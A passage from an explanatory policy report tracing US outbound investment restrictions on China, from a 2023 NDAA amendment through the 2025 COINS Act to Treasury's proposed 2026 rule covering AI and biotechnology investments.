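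Nikakhtar, who had administered those controls, disagreed. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they covered goods and technology of American origin and certain items made with American technology. They did not stop a company from forming a joint venture or building a plant in China and then developing new technology there. In her view, the United States had no legal means of stopping this. Her account fits McCaul's complaint that export controls could not prevent investors from sharing their contacts and experience with a company.

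McHenry overstated his case on this point in his letter, since an American generally needed no license to help a Chinese company recruit an executive. Toomey had doubted that such help was dangerous enough to regulate, but McHenry did not address that separate question because he denied that there was a gap.

### Acting without allies

Industry's main concern was that the United States would act alone. According to CSIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in July 2023 that broad unilateral restrictions on sales would weaken American chip companies and provoke retaliation from China. Think tank researchers made a similar argument about restrictions on investment, saying that China could turn to investors from other countries and American firms would lose the business for nothing. The Commerce and Treasury Departments had raised the same worry about European and Asian competitors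 while the Biden administration was preparing its executive order.

McHenry used this argument in favor of sanctions, which he said the United States could coordinate with the rest of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. But H.R. 760 itself required nothing of allies, and several allies were already considering controls on investment. The European Commission's economic security strategy had recommended an outbound screening system, and G7 leaders had said in May 2023 that such measures could be useful. CSIS cautioned that the European Union would need all its members to agree, which would be difficult.

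Mulvenon thought waiting for allies was a mistake. At the 2022 hearing, he praised Casey and Cornyn's earlier bill because it let the United States move first and "let our allies catch up with us". McCaul and Meeks tried to give other governments a reason to follow. Their ban would have exempted American purchases of stakes in companies based outside the countries of concern if the President found that the host government had a comparable program.

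The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a notification requirement. A European fund can replace an American fund only if the American fund withdraws, and under the amendment American funds could have gone ahead with every deal they reported.

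## How much of the amendment later became law?

Most of the amendment's notification system became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which also lets the Treasury ban investments. The act added a Title VIII to the Defense Production Act, as Casey and Cornyn had proposed, and required Americans to notify the Treasury of certain deals. By then the Treasury already banned some investments and required notice of others under an executive order.

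### The executive order and the 2025 rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, fifteen days after the Senate vote. It directed the Treasury to ban American investment in some Chinese technology and to require notice of other deals. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the order did not provide for case-by-case review like that of CFIUS, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or neither.

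The U.S. Department of the Treasury published the rules for its Outbound Investment Security Program on 15 November 2024, and the program took effect on 2 January 2025 (*Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). The program applies only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It bans nearly all covered quantum investments. In the other two sectors, it bans the riskier investments and requires notice of others. For AI, it bans investments in companies developing systems for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or any system trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. Investors must notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing a deal that involves a system trained with more than 10²³ operations or intended for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

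The Treasury exempted publicly traded securities and some investment-fund stakes of $2 million or less. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Treasury as aiming to target investments likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits". McCaul had worried about the same combination of money and help, which a pension fund rarely provides when it buys shares on an exchange.

### The attempts of 2024

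A later president could have revoked the order, so supporters in Congress still wanted a statute. In 2024 McCaul proposed an amendment to the next NDAA, but that bill also became law without an outbound investment program, probably because House Republicans had still not settled whether to regulate sectors or sanction named companies.

The closest attempt came on 17 December that year, when congressional leaders released a bill to keep the government funded. One of its titles combined investment bans with notification requirements, as AGORA's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act 2025* (2024) records. Speaker Johnson had thus accepted something stricter than the amendment he dropped a year earlier. The agreement collapsed the next day, when Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the bill. Congress then passed a much shorter one without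 the investment title. Some Democrats accused Musk of protecting Tesla's business in China, but his public complaints were mainly about the bill's length and spending, and the shorter version also left out many measures unrelated to China.

Casey also cosponsored S. 5598, a separate Senate bill with similar rules. It expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Casey left the Senate the same day, having lost his seat in the November election.

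### What changed in the House

Andy Barr had signed McHenry's letter against the amendment in 2023, but in 2025 he sponsored a bill that went well beyond notification. U.S. Congress' *H.R.2246 Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act* (2025) combined sanctions on certain Chinese companies with bans and notification requirements for investment in China. Barr had also sponsored H.R. 760, the sanctions bill that McHenry preferred to the amendment, so the new bill let him keep the sanctions approach while accepting sector rules.

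The COINS Act used the same combination. Its statement of purpose is almost identical to the one in Barr's bill, except that the part about investment refers to "countries of concern" instead of China alone. The similarity suggests that the final compromise drew heavily on his bill.

However, the act's sanctions are much milder than those in H.R. 760. The enacted text, *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (U.S. Congress, 2025), lets the President forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt if the company knowingly does significant business in the defense or surveillance sector. The provision does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from trading with it, although the President can still impose blocking sanctions under other laws.

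McHenry's retirement from Congress in January 2025 cannot be the whole explanation, since House leaders had accepted bans in the spending bill while he was still a chairman. The Treasury program probably helped. Investors were already complying with it, and some business groups supported its narrow approach, though they worried that foreign firms would take over American business in China. Trump's "America First Investment Policy" of February 2025 also directed the Treasury to consider expanding the restrictions, so House Republicans could support them as their president's policy.

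Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) credits the House select committee on China with prompting the COINS Act. The law firm Covington (2025) saw a bipartisan consensus that the restrictions should be based on a statute as well as executive action. The House passed the final $900 billion defense bill by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech*. These votes are weak evidence of that consensus because they were on the whole bill.

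### What the COINS Act kept

Cornyn introduced the measure as a separate bill the day before Trump signed the NDAA. His cosponsors included Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Dan Sullivan, who had also joined the 2023 amendment. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2025), covers the amendment's four countries and adds Cuba and Venezuela.

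The act makes the amendment's central requirement, that investors report certain deals, the legal minimum and lets the Treasury decide whether to ban any. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments*, the Treasury "may prohibit" deals involving a prohibited technology. It must require notice of deals involving notifiable technologies, and of any deals involving prohibited technologies that it chooses not to ban. American investors would still have to report these deals if a future Treasury Secretary lifted every ban.

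Many of the administrative provisions also became law. The Treasury must promptly check whether notices are complete, look for unreported deals where information is "reasonably available", and keep filings confidential. It must send Congress an annual report that lists the notices and breaks them down by technology, type of deal and country. The Treasury and Commerce Departments must testify each year on the security threats from American investment. The law also keeps the instruction to choose the least burdensome effective rule.

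The act covers four of the amendment's six technologies: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and hypersonics. It omits satellite communications and laser scanning and adds high-performance computing as a fifth sector, which makes its list the same as the one in McCaul's 2023 bill. The Treasury can add technologies by regulation after consulting Congress and taking public comment, so it could restore the two omitted sectors without a new law.

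### What it dropped or changed

The act requires notice within 30 days after a deal closes, whereas the amendment would generally have required it 14 days before closing. The amendment would therefore have given officials a short period in which they might have used another legal power to stop the deal. The Treasury can now order an investor to sell a stake acquired in breach of a ban, but it cannot do so for a notifiable deal that later raises concerns.

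Congress also removed most of the amendment's broad category of operational ties. The act does not cover a maintenance contract with a Chinese chip factory or a seat on a start-up's board by itself. It covers purchases of shares, loans with shareholder-like rights, joint ventures, new operations in a country of concern and stakes in some foreign funds. It covers the transfer of know-how mainly when it accompanies one of these transactions, although the Treasury may add other transactions that contribute to a country's military or surveillance capabilities.

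The act exempts publicly traded shares, as the 2025 rules did. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress want to regulate portfolio investment too, because they think it supports Chinese companies in strategic sectors. The President can use the new sanctions power against purchases of listed shares, but only in defense and surveillance companies. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the act also exempts underwriting for stock market listings, which the 2025 rules cover.

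In other respects the law is broader than the amendment. It covers businesses that American companies control abroad and Americans who knowingly direct a foreign fund's investments, two of the gaps Akin Gump had found. The ownership test now starts at exactly 50 percent, so it would cover a Singapore chip designer in which two Chinese companies each own a quarter. The test also covers companies subject to the "direction or control" of a country of concern or its businesses, regardless of how large a stake they hold in the company. The law has no general exemption for Chinese companies owned by Americans, though it exempts some transfers within a corporate group.

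The Treasury must let investors ask confidentially whether a deal would fall under a ban. It may also publish a database of companies that work on the listed technologies, but the database would not be exhaustive, so investors could not assume that a company missing from it was outside the rules.

Congress authorized $150 million a year for the first two years, whereas the amendment had named no amount. Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue regulations. The whole act expires seven years after enactment, in December 2032.

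### The proposed rule of October 2026

The Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026. They would ban far more than the 2025 rules, particularly in AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make covered investments in companies that develop any "super intelligence system".

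*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, an Associated Press report by Wiseman and Tang (2026), describes "superintelligence" as Trump's favored term for AI in general, so the term does not mean an AI that surpasses humans. According to Rhodium Group, the proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The Treasury would drop the computing thresholds because the technology is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced systems.

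The proposal would probably cover a Chinese company that makes translation software, and would bar an American investor from buying a stake in it unless an exception applied. Wiseman and Tang report exceptions for stock purchases and for investments of $50,000 or less. The amendment might also have covered the company, but would have required only a notice from the investor.

The Treasury also used its power to add a sector by proposing a ban on biotechnology investment. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines, biofuels, explosives or dangerous toxins, as well as developers of brain-computer interfaces. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), quotes the Treasury's reasons, which include biological weapons, mass surveillance and "harm to U.S. supply chain security". Casey's original bill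 had also covered medicines, but he was concerned about factories moving abroad, while the proposed rule would restrict investment in foreign companies.

Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to require notices for biotechnology first, so that it could learn about the risks before banning anything. Rhodium reports that the Treasury is concerned that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European competitors kept theirs.

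A deal that would otherwise only require notification would also become illegal if the Chinese company or one of its affiliates or subsidiaries appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a planned list of biotechnology companies. McHenry had wanted the government to act against named companies instead of regulating sectors, but the Treasury would do both.

Wiley's account of the proposed countries omits Venezuela, probably because the act names it only "under the regime of" Nicolás Maduro, who lost power in January 2026.

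As of early December 2026, all of this is still a proposal. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, and the 2025 rules remain in force until it finishes the rulemaking.

| | Amendment (2023) | Treasury rules (2025) | COINS Act (2025) | Proposed rule (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | China, with Hong Kong and Macau; Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Maduro | The act's list without Venezuela |
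| **Technologies** | Semiconductors, AI, quantum, hypersonics, satellite communications, laser scanning | Semiconductors, AI, quantum | Semiconductors, AI, quantum, hypersonics, high-performance computing | The act's five, plus biotechnology |
| **Kinds of deal** | Shares, some debt, new subsidiaries, joint ventures, operational ties | Shares, some debt, new operations, joint ventures, some fund stakes | Largely the same as the 2025 rules, with more exceptions | Broadly the act's list, above $50,000 |
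| **Timing of notice** | Usually 14 days before closing | Within 30 days after closing | Within 30 days after closing | Within 30 days after closing, as the act requires |
| **Power to ban** | None | Yes, for the riskiest activities | Yes, at the Treasury's discretion | Yes, including all AI developers and much of biotechnology |
| **Listed shares** | Apparently covered | Exempt | Exempt, but the President may ban purchases in some defense and surveillance companies | Exempt |
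| **Penalties** | No fine specified; court orders | Civil fines, forced sale of banned investments, criminal penalties for willful violations | Civil fines of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the deal's value, whichever is greater; forced sale of banned investments | Civil fines, as the act requires |

### About 100 notices in 21 months

The Treasury received about 100 notices in roughly the first 21 months of the program, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned semiconductors and AI. These figures are the best evidence so far of what a notification rule produces, but they have several possible explanations.

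There may have been few deals. American venture investment in China had fallen to a ten-year low by 2023, according to McHenry's letter, so the Treasury may have started counting after most investors had left. The rules may also have discouraged some of those who remained. An investor who has to report one deal might reasonably fear that the next will be illegal, and the 2026 proposal suggests that this fear was justified.

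The number also reflects how narrow the program is. Investors do not file when they buy listed shares, and banned deals should not produce notices because they should not happen. A company can also fall outside the definitions. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins that had moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposed rule would take into account where a company mainly does business and who can direct its management, which would make such a move less useful for avoiding review.

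*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes the first known penalty. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the Treasury as required, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the investment. It imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

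The amendment might not have covered that deal, because the buyer was a Chinese fund. The proposed rule would probably make the same investment illegal.

One penalty is too little evidence to show how common non-compliance is. The Treasury says it has closely monitored other investments that may have been banned or gone unreported, but it doesn't say how many. Comparing its records with commercial databases of Chinese funding rounds would help. If American participation fell sharply after January 2025 while European participation held steady, deterrence would be a better explanation than a general lack of deals. Even then, the effects of the notification rule and the bans would be hard to separate.

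The count of notices does not show how much money was involved, whether the investors brought useful expertise, or whether any notice led officials to act. It is also a poor guide to how many notices the amendment would have produced. The amendment covered more countries, included service contracts and apparently listed shares, and had no computing threshold for AI. It could have produced many times more notices unless the Treasury had written broad exceptions.

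The proposed rule would change the number again, because it would ban AI deals that now require only notification but extend the notification requirement to many ordinary semiconductor businesses, including chip testing and assembly. Congress should get a fuller account by June 2027, when the Treasury's first annual report under the COINS Act is due.
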